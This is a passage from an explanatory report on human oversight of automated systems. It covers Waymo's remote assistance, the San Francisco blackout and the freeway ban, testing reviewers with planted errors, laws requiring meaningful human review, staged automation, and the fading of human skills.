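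Some drivers will need more than ten seconds to take over. If 98% of drivers respond in time and 100,000 cars each make one request a week, 2,000 requests a week get no timely response. The car therefore needs a safe fallback that it can reach without human help, such as stopping out of traffic. Once the fallback is good enough, the driver is needed mainly to continue the journey.

That may be one reason few companies sell these systems. In July 2026, the institute described cars with them as "very rare", and Mercedes-Benz had left Drive Pilot out of its updated S-Class early that year.

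**Removing the driver** makes the automatic fallback essential. Stopping the car fits Bainbridge's advice to shut down automatically where this is simple and causes little disruption, as it often is on a quiet city street. But stopping is safe only if the software has correctly identified where the car is and what has just happened. In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi operated by Cruise. The robotaxi hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over with her trapped underneath and dragged her about six metres. Pulling over is often right after a minor collision, but anyone who had got out to look would have known not to move the car. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits later that month.

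Tesla is also trying to remove the driver. According to TechYes (2026), most of its robotaxis still carried a safety driver in the front passenger seat when the company answered questions from US Senator Ed Markey in early 2026. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in July that Tesla was testing driverless vehicles, and described Waymo as the largest robotaxi company.

### How remote help works

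A Waymo car can request advice from a remote worker when its software is uncertain how to proceed. The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) quotes Waymo as saying that these workers "do not directly control, steer, or drive the vehicle". Particle News, summarising Waymo's letter to Markey, adds that the car can reject their advice and that the workers don't passively monitor live video. Most requests end before anyone answers because the car resolves the situation by itself.

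Signal delays are one reason for remote workers to advise a car instead of steering it. Waymo reported a typical one-way delay of 150 milliseconds from its US centres and 250 milliseconds from those abroad. With the longer delay, a worker sees the road as it was a quarter of a second ago, and a command takes another quarter of a second to reach the car. At 50 km/h, the car travels about seven metres in that half second, not counting the worker's reaction time.

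The delay matters much less at low speed. According to TechYes, Tesla told Markey that its staff occasionally drive its robotaxis remotely at up to 10 miles per hour. At Waymo, only a US-based team that deals with crashes and other incidents can prompt a stopped car to move, at 2 miles per hour.

Remote help also lets one person serve many cars. Suppose each car needs one two-minute call every two hours. An operator responsible for 30 cars then gets 15 calls an hour, which take 30 minutes in total. If the calls arrive at random, half of them come while the operator is on another call, and the average wait is about a minute. That wait is usually acceptable for a car that has stopped somewhere safe.

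The calculation assumes that the cars need help at different times. If a power cut makes all 30 cars call at once, the last one waits 58 minutes. Answering every car within two minutes would take 15 operators instead of one, and 14 of them would have almost nothing to do on a normal day.

Waymo (2026) reports that in February it had about 70 remote workers on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or about one for every 43. According to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026), about half of these workers are in the Philippines, and Waymo is the only company Senator Markey questioned that uses overseas staff. Markey has asked NHTSA to investigate how the industry uses remote workers. His office (2026) argues that a driverless car needs much stricter safeguards for remote help than one with a safety driver. This is reasonable, because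 nobody in a driverless car can take over if the connection fails or the queue is long.

### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025 a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about 30% of San Francisco and put out traffic lights across the city. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send a remote worker a request to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) says the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that these requests came in a "concentrated spike" and created a backlog. Cars waiting for answers added to the congestion.

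According to the city's transport authority, SFCTA, more than 1,500 Waymo cars stalled at dark junctions or in traffic lanes, and people had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times. Stalled cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire. City officials also complained that Waymo once took almost an hour to respond to them.

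If each of the 1,500 cars had needed one two-minute call, and all 70 remote workers had done nothing else, the last car would have waited about 40 minutes. This estimate is rough because the staffing figure comes from two months later and Waymo hasn't published how long its calls take. Some cars would also have needed help again at the next dark junction.

Stopping and waiting is a safe fallback for one car, but not when hundreds do it on the same streets. Stanford CIS, a research centre at Stanford Law School, notes that some robotaxis were blocking others, so somebody might have had to free them in a particular order. Remote workers who treat each car as a separate case may not be able to do that.

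Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety, told Fortune (2025) that the software in Waymo's cars didn't appear to have failed during the San Francisco outage, and called the episode an "operational management failure". Missy Cummings, who directs a research centre at George Mason University, sees the episode as a reason to regulate remote operations, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025).

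Both diagnoses fit the facts better than a simple shortage of staff. If each of the 1,500 cars had carried a driver, each driver could have crossed the junctions or pulled over without waiting in a queue for help. Without drivers, every car needed the same small group of people at the same moment. A company can prepare for this by limiting how many cars it runs in one area, rehearsing a citywide failure, and pausing the service before the queue becomes long.

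Waymo eventually paused its service and told its cars to pull over and park. It has since given the cars information about power cuts so that they can cross dark junctions more decisively. The cars' requests for confirmation date from Waymo's early deployment, when it had fewer cars. Dropping some of these requests reduces human control over each crossing, but frees remote workers to help the cars that need it.

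At a city hearing in March 2026, Waymo apologised for the disruption. It declined to say how long its cars had blocked traffic or when it would have enough capacity to respond faster. It also wouldn't give the ratio of remote workers to cars, although it had published fleet-wide figures two weeks earlier. Without these answers, the city can't judge whether Waymo's cars would block traffic again after an earthquake.

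### Waymo's crash record

The case for removing the driver is strong on ordinary days. Waymo reports that its cars drove 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026 and had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. That is 82% fewer, a difference of 841 crashes over the whole distance. Crashes that caused serious injury or death were 95% less common.

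Waymo calculated these figures itself, and they depend on some assumptions. For example, it raised human drivers' injury-crash rate because people don't report about 32% of these crashes to the police. Without this adjustment, the reduction would be about 74% instead of 82%, so most of the reduction doesn't depend on it.

The insurers' institute reached a similar conclusion independently. Its researchers excluded trivial incidents, counting only crashes that a person would typically report to the police. Over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes than human drivers and 81% fewer injury crashes. The overall reduction was 76% in Phoenix but only 35% in San Francisco. In Austin, where the sample was small, Waymo's crash rate was 4% higher than that of human drivers.

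The evidence still has gaps. As the Inquirer notes, robotaxis often drive empty, so fewer people are on board to be injured in a crash. Waymo's comparison with human drivers also leaves out freeways. Even 271 million miles is too short a distance to compare deaths, because American drivers would cause only about three fatal crashes over that distance.

The comparison is also with ordinary drivers, including drunk and tired ones, and it doesn't test whether an attentive supervisor would have prevented some of Waymo's remaining crashes. But it shows that a car with no supervisor can be much safer than the average driver, so a company that wants to add one needs evidence that the supervisor would help.

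### The freeway ban

On 11 November 2026 California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. According to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026), three of the cars had entered an active construction closure on Route 101 near Burlingame, and another appeared to try to get around highway patrol officers holding back traffic. The DMV called the freeway service an "imminent hazard to public safety" because workers and equipment are present in construction zones.

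Paoletto (2026), in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, reports no injuries or collision at the construction site. But similar incidents in May had already led to restrictions and corrective measures, which evidently hadn't solved the problem. Waymo also paused freeway rides in its other markets. Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, notes that safety problems had already halted Waymo's freeway rides in California once that year.

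The ban is consistent with the crash record because the two cover different roads and kinds of failure. An 82% reduction in injury crashes on city streets can't show how a car will behave around construction workers on a freeway. Crash counts also leave out a car that drives into a closed lane without hitting anyone, so a regulator that waited for injuries would learn about this fault only after someone was hurt.

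A human driver who misread the cones could still respond to a worker waving or a police officer swerving across the lanes. Remote help is a poor substitute because it depends on the car requesting it. If the car mistakes a closed lane for an open one, nothing triggers a request, and Waymo's remote workers aren't watching its video. Adding more workers wouldn't fix this. Waymo would need better detection of closures, live information from highway agencies, or a separate check that makes the car slow down and request help whenever it detects cones or flashing lights.

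Stopping is also a worse fallback on a freeway than on a city street, since a stationary car in a fast lane can cause a crash. The DMV responded by barring Waymo's cars from freeways instead of withdrawing its permit. Waymo can keep serving city streets, where its record is good, but must show the DMV that it has fixed the problem before returning to freeways.

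## Testing human control and changing the degree of automation

An organisation that relies on people to catch its software's mistakes should have to show that they do, just as Waymo has to show that its driverless cars can recognise a closed lane before they return to California's freeways. The organisation can test this by giving these people known errors and counting how many they notice.

### Inserting known errors

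A benefits agency could test its officers in five steps:

1. Choose the kinds of error that matter, such as income averaged over the wrong months or a tax record that belongs to someone else.
2. Plant these errors in claims that a separate team has already decided correctly, and mix them into the normal queue.
3. Record how many planted errors the officers catch and how many correct outputs they wrongly reverse.
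4. Time each response.
5. Rehearse stopping the whole system.

The officers should know that the agency runs tests, but not which claims are tests. They should also be tested under their usual workload, because a quiet week would make them seem better at catching errors than they normally are. The agency has to block the planted letters from going out, or an officer who misses an error will send a false demand for money to a real person.

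Planted errors should be rare, since people look harder when they expect to find errors. At one planted error for every 50 real claims, planting 200 errors requires 10,000 real claims. Ten officers who each handle 60 claims a day would finish in 17 working days.

Rehearsing the stop shows whether the person on duty can find the control, is allowed to use it without calling a manager, and knows what happens to half-finished work. The agency should measure the time from when somebody notices the fault until the last letter goes out, not until someone presses the button. If the software sends 100 letters a minute and halts 12 minutes after somebody notices the fault, 1,200 more people receive a letter.

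Many organisations already know their override rate, meaning how often reviewers change the software's output, but this rate alone doesn't measure whether reviewers correct errors. Suppose software gets 100 of 10,000 decisions wrong, and two reviewers each override 1% of the decisions. The first overrides exactly the 100 wrong ones. The second overrides 100 at random, which corrects about one error and creates about 99 new ones.

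### Measuring sensitivity

Suppose the officers catch 60 of the 200 planted errors, or 30%, give or take about 6 percentage points. Suppose they also reverse 50 of 1,000 outputs that the separate team has confirmed as correct, or 5%.

Signal detection theory combines the two figures. It assumes that each output gives the reviewer an impression of how wrong it looks, and that the reviewer overrides it when this impression passes a cut-off. Wrong outputs look worse on average, but some correct ones look bad and some wrong ones look fine. The reviewer's sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations:

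d′ = z(share of errors caught) − z(share of correct outputs reversed)

The function z converts a share into a position on a bell curve, where 50% is zero and smaller shares are negative. For the officers, d′ = z(0.30) − z(0.05) = −0.52 + 1.64, or about 1.1. A d′ of zero would mean they reversed correct and wrong outputs at the same rate.

Officers with the same sensitivity can produce very different results, depending on how suspicious they are:

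| Correct outputs reversed | Errors caught when d′ is 1.1 |
|---|---|
| 1% | 11% |
| 5% | 30% |
| 20% | 61% |

An agency that told its officers to be more suspicious could therefore double their catch rate without making them any better at recognising errors.

Sensitivity also helps an organisation decide how readily its reviewers should override. The reviewer in the earlier loan example had a d′ of about 1.9, but review cost slightly more than it saved. If the reviewer overrode only in clearer cases, so that wrong overrides fell from 3% to 1%, they would still catch about a third of the errors. Review would then cost $39 per application and prevent $49 of loss. If the reviewer's d′ were 1.1, review would not be worthwhile for this bank, however readily they overrode.

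Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, calculate how large such tests need to be. In their example, testing with 100 errors and 100 correct cases gives d′ a standard error of about 0.25. Using 400 correct cases cuts it to 0.16, because most of the uncertainty comes from the small number of wrong reversals. The agency's larger test would put its officers' d′ between about 0.9 and 1.3. It couldn't rank the ten officers, because each would see only 20 planted errors, and a 30% catch rate on 20 errors is uncertain by about 20 percentage points either way.

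The result also applies only to the kinds of error planted in the test, which can't include any that its designers didn't think of. The 60 errors caught might be 55 of 100 obvious ones and 5 of 100 subtle ones, so the agency should report the results for each kind separately.

Gan and Gan also describe using the test for people who work with an automatic checker. If the people and the checker contribute independent evidence, the square of their joint d′ should equal the sum of the squares of their separate d′ values. Officers with a d′ of 1.1 and a checker with a d′ of 2.0 should together reach about 2.3, and catch 74% of errors while reversing 5% of correct outputs. If they catch only 64% at the same reversal rate, they are doing no better than the checker alone. The officers may be deferring to the checker or detecting only the errors it already detects.

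### Testing feeds, drivers and remote operators

For a feed control, errors are videos that still appear after the user has asked not to see them. Testers can count these in accounts with the same viewing history, as Kaplan and colleagues did on TikTok. They should also count wanted videos that disappear, such as football highlights removed along with betting adverts. Repeating the count after a week, and after closing and reopening the app, shows whether the effect lasts.

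Automated accounts can't show whether people find the control, so the platform also needs to give real users a task, such as "stop seeing betting videos", and watch what they do.

Drivers should be tested in a simulator or on a closed track. If the driver is supposed to watch constantly, the car should make a mistake, such as heading for a line of cones, without alerting the driver. The tester records how many drivers intervene before a fixed point, and how many brake when the car is driving correctly. If the driver only has to take over on request, the request should come after a long uneventful stretch. Only each driver's first handover should count, because drivers respond faster once they have been through one. The tester should also tell some drivers not to respond, to check where the car stops.

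A company can mix recorded scenes into its remote operators' real calls, including some in which the car's proposed path leads into a closed lane. The company should intercept the answers to these test calls before they reach a car. It also needs to rehearse losing the connection and receiving hundreds of calls at once, as in the San Francisco blackout.

### What counts as human review in law

Several laws distinguish real human review from a signature:

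| Law | What it requires | In force |
|---|---|---|
| EU GDPR, Article 22 | Limits decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects | Since 2018 |
| UK GDPR, Articles 22A to 22D | Safeguards for significant decisions made without "meaningful human involvement" | Since February 2026 |
| Colorado's SB 26-189 | "Meaningful human review" on request after an adverse decision, where commercially reasonable | From 1 January 2027 |
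| California's privacy regulations | Notices and other duties for decisions made without human involvement | From 1 January 2027 |

Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) allows solely automated decisions only if a contract makes them necessary, a law authorises them or the person explicitly consents. If the decision is based on a contract or consent, the person can demand human intervention, give their side and contest the result. Under European regulators' guidance, a company can't avoid the article by adding token human involvement. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it.

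Hennis (2026) reports in *Meaningful Human Involvement Is Not A Rubber Stamp* that the Dutch regulator fined Uber almost €825 million for fully automated decisions about drivers. Uber's software suspended accounts over suspected fraud and permanently deactivated some drivers with low ratings. The regulator also found that Uber had failed to tell drivers that the decisions were automated. Uber is appealing and says people are now involved in these decisions.

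The United Kingdom used to have the same general ban on solely automated decisions, but now allows most of them if the organisation provides safeguards. Article 22C requires the organisation to tell people about significant decisions and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. Stricter limits remain for sensitive data, such as health records.

Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights said in September 2026 that the "mere presence" of a person isn't enough. Crick (2026) explains in *Human rights in the loop* that the committee wants reviewers who are informed and independent enough to form a view that isn't simply shaped by the software's output. Crick, a government scientific adviser writing in a personal capacity, adds that reviewers need permission and practical power to act on that view in the time available. The committee's report advises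 the government and doesn't change the law.

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* has the most detailed definition of human review. A reviewer must have training for the task, the authority to change the decision, and enough information to understand the system's limitations and the main factors behind its output. The reviewer must also consider the available primary evidence and "not default to the system output".

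Staney (2026), in *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof*, describes the rules that the state's attorney general adopted on 19 November 2026. If an employer looks at an AI's score for a candidate before or during a hiring decision, the rules presume that the score influenced the decision, which brings the AI system under the law. The employer can rebut this by showing that the person who decided

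- independently analysed substantial information other than the AI's output
- had the time reasonably necessary to do so
- had the authority to carry out their own review
- had expertise in the subject.

A manager can probably rebut the presumption if they interview every candidate and read their work samples, but can't if they hire the top name on a ranked list without looking at anything else.

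If a rejected candidate asks for a human review, the employer must confirm the request within 10 days and finish the review within 45, and AI may not assist. The ban on AI keeps a second AI opinion from influencing the reviewer, but it could also stop the reviewer from using AI to search a long file for a missing document.

According to Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, California's regulations don't cover a decision if a person knows how to interpret the system's output, analyses it along with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the result. A company with such a reviewer can therefore be exempt from California's rules but still subject to Colorado's.

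Staney reports that Colorado's rules were not yet final on 3 December and that a court order has suspended enforcement until two weeks after a judge rules on a challenge by the AI company xAI. According to Tech Jack Solutions, the attorney general agreed to a pause on 27 April, before the legislature replaced the law that xAI had challenged. A company that plans to rely on the pause should therefore check that the order covers the new law.

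In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) also asked on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce for at least twelve months between the final rules and the date the first duties take effect. The attorney general had promised to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations", but Crenshaw objected that this promise isn't binding.

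### How useful are the legal tests?

These laws describe the conditions for a good review, such as time, authority and evidence. None of their definitions sets a minimum share of errors that reviewers must catch. An officer could meet every condition and still have a d′ close to zero.

Colorado's rules also accept a decision that contradicts the AI's output as evidence of independent judgement. Hennis similarly suggests that reviewers should disagree often enough to prove that they can. But careful reviewers of very accurate software will rarely have reason to disagree, and a company could manufacture disagreements by reversing decisions that hardly matter. Tests with planted errors would provide better evidence because they show whether reviewers disagree when the software is wrong.

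The August draft of the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026) shows why it matters what a human reviewer examines. In one example, a landlord's software recommends against renewing a lease because of past rule violations, but the tenant has proof of being cleared of some of them. Checking that the software worked properly would not reveal this problem, because the software never had that information. The reviewer has to consider the tenant's evidence.

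In another example, a shop's software refuses someone a credit card. The reviewer confirms only that the software worked as intended and that the applicant's credit score was below the threshold. This is a much weaker safeguard because it would catch a malfunction, but not a mistake in the credit record or circumstances that make the score misleading.

The draft justifies the difference partly by the stakes. Its factors for deciding whether a review is commercially reasonable include the size of the harm, whether the harm can be reversed, and the cost of the review. It presumes that review is reasonable when someone faces a severe and irreversible loss of a basic need, such as housing. It would also require a record of what evidence the reviewer had, when they looked at it, and why they made their decision. An auditor could use these records to find rushed decisions like those ProPublica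 reported at Cigna.

### Raising automation in stages

Test results should also affect how much the software does. Shneiderman writes of an evolution of control, in which people hand over functions as machines prove reliable. This can take decades, as it did with automatic transmissions. A benefits agency could move in four stages:

| Stage | Who decides | What the agency learns | When to stop or go back |
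|---|---|---|---|
| Silent trial | Officers, who can't see the software's output | How often the software would have been wrong | It makes more serious errors than the officers |
| Advice | Officers, who judge first and then see the output | Whether the advice improves decisions | Officers catch fewer planted errors than before |
| Limited automation | Software approves clear claims in one region | How many automatic approvals are wrong | Errors in a random sample pass a set limit |
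| Wider automation | Software approves clear claims everywhere | Whether accuracy lasts as claims change | The same limit, or an update that nobody has tested |

A silent trial can't harm claimants, but it doesn't show how officers will react to the software's output. Sometimes it also can't show whether the software was right, because when a loan is refused, for example, nobody learns whether the applicant would have repaid it. A carmaker has a similar problem when it compares its software's plans with a driver's actions. Once the two differ, it can only simulate what would have happened if the car had followed the software's plan.

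A staged release has to last long enough to reveal rare faults. If an update makes a car brake dangerously once in every 100,000 hours of driving, 10,000 cars that each drive an hour a day need 30 days to have a 95% chance of showing the fault at least once. Doubling the number of cars would halve the wait but expose twice as many people to the fault each day. Life-critical systems are often better released first under limited conditions, such as daylight and low speeds, so that a fault does less harm when it appears.

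The agency should decide before the release what results would make it return to the previous level of automation, because nobody yet has a success to defend. Suppose it accepts a 2% error rate in automatic approvals and checks a random 300 each week, so that it expects six errors. If it agrees to go back whenever it finds 12 or more, chance alone will cause it to do so about once a year. If the error rate rose to 5%, the agency would go back within a week about 80% of the time.

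Whoever orders a reduction in automation shouldn't have to explain the fault first, because finding the cause may take months. The reduction can also be limited to some settings, as when California barred Waymo from freeways but not from city streets.

### Approved plans for updating medical AI

Updates complicate this process because a new version may behave differently from the one that passed the tests. If regulators required a new application for every change, they would delay improvements to software that developers can retrain often.

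In the United States, a law from December 2022 lets the FDA approve a "predetermined change control plan" along with a medical device. The FDA's guidance for AI devices, first finalised in December 2024, asks for three things:

- a description of the changes the manufacturer expects to make
- a protocol for developing, testing and releasing each change, including the results it must achieve
- an assessment of the benefits and risks.

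The manufacturer can then make the listed changes without a new application if it follows the protocol. For example, it might use images from a new type of scanner to retrain software that reads X-rays, and release the new version only if it misses no more fractures than the old one. A change outside the plan may need a new application.

Under these plans, people approve the rules for updating instead of each update, just as they set operating limits for a machine that acts too quickly for them to approve each action. The plans work only if the test in the protocol measures what matters to patients. Hospitals also have to check updates themselves. For example, a clinic that updates its mammography software has to check how many women the new version would send to a second radiologist, which it can do with a short silent trial on its own patients.

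Hospitals and other deployers can't run such checks on changes they don't know about. Colorado's law will require developers to notify deployers within a reasonable time of any update likely to materially affect a system's performance, including changes to default settings.

### When people lose the skill

A plan to fall back on people assumes that they can still do the work. The best-known evidence that they may not be able to comes from colonoscopy. A 2025 study at four Polish centres examined colonoscopies that doctors performed without AI. Gan and Gan report that doctors found adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of these patients before their centres introduced AI and 22.4% afterwards.

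The study was observational, so the fall in detection may have come from differences between patients, or from doctors making less effort when the AI was off, rather than from lost skill. Even if using AI caused the whole fall, its overall effect could still be good. If AI raised detection by six points when it was on, the gain would offset the fall at a centre that used it in half of its procedures.

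In a study of 126 randomly chosen airline pilots, recent flying practice was a better predictor of how well they flew a manual approach than total experience was. Other research found that pilots who rely on automation keep their hand-flying skills better than the mental skills that manual flight also needs, such as tracking the aircraft's position. In 2013 the FAA encouraged airlines to include more manual flying, but three years later government auditors found that the agency could not determine how often pilots flew by hand.

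Gan and Gan use a mathematical model to show why better software can make the problem worse. People's skill prevents fewer additional errors when an automatic checker already catches most of them, so an organisation that minimises its costs pays for less practice. They simulate three organisations whose checkers fail after a long period of working well:

| Checker | Errors caught while it works | Errors caught when it first fails | Ten periods later |
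|---|---|---|---|
| Least informative | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.8% |
| Intermediate | 91.1% | 50.0% | 74.6% |
| Most informative | 99.3% | 21.5% | 71.5% |

The organisation with the best checker isn't being careless, because in the model it bears the full cost of every missed error. Over a long history it misses 8.8% of errors, compared with 15.0% for the organisation with the weakest checker. Letting skills fade can therefore have the lowest average cost and still be unacceptable where missed errors on a single day could kill people. For such cases, Gan and Gan suggest setting a minimum detection rate for periods when the checker is unavailable. Guaranteeing 50% detection raises costs by about 15% for the organisation with the best checker and adds nothing for the other two.

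These results are simulated and depend on assumptions about how quickly skills fade and recover. The model also assumes that people and the checker can largely substitute for each other. Where software makes expert judgement more valuable, for example by referring the hardest cases to experts, an organisation may have good reason to keep its experts in practice.

Retraining after a failure comes too late to replace practice. If people lose 10% of their skill each month and new training takes four months to have any effect, a team that needs a skill level of at least 1 throughout has to start at about 1.37. An organisation without that reserve can accept more false alarms for a while. In the simulation, letting reviewers stop 20% of correct outputs instead of 5% raises the worst-prepared organisation's detection rate from 21.5% to 50.6%.

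### The cost of unaided practice

Some industries already require people to keep in practice. According to Gan and Gan, licensed nuclear reactor operators in the United States must work at least seven eight-hour or five twelve-hour shifts every quarter. Those who work fewer must complete 40 hours under supervision before they resume, and every operator takes an annual operating test. Airline pilots must have made three take-offs and landings in the preceding 90 days.

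Minimum hours are easy to enforce, but they don't show whether people can still catch errors. Ten routine shifts may include no emergencies, so the operators' annual test and simulator training matter more for emergency skills.

The benefits agency could have each officer decide 5% of claims, or three a day, without the software's output. If each of these takes 15 minutes instead of seven and a half, the extra time is about 5% of the officer's day. The software can check each decision before it takes effect, which protects the claimant and gives the officer immediate feedback. The results also give the agency a regular measure of how well its staff would manage if the software failed.

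This arrangement suits work that someone can check afterwards. A radiologist can read a mammogram unaided and then look at the AI's marks before anyone contacts the patient. If a doctor misses an adenoma during a colonoscopy, it may stay in place for years. Practicing on recorded procedures would therefore be safer than switching the AI off, although it doesn't let doctors practice handling the instrument.

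Practice isn't always worthwhile. Gan and Gan accept that an organisation may need little or no human reserve if it has a second independent checker or can safely pause the work until the first is working again. A streaming service can show a list of popular films while its recommender is down, and a driver couldn't do an airbag's job even with practice. The benefits agency could pause its repayment letters for a week without much harm, but it couldn't pause payments to people who need the money for food. Its officers should therefore practise approving claims before anything else.
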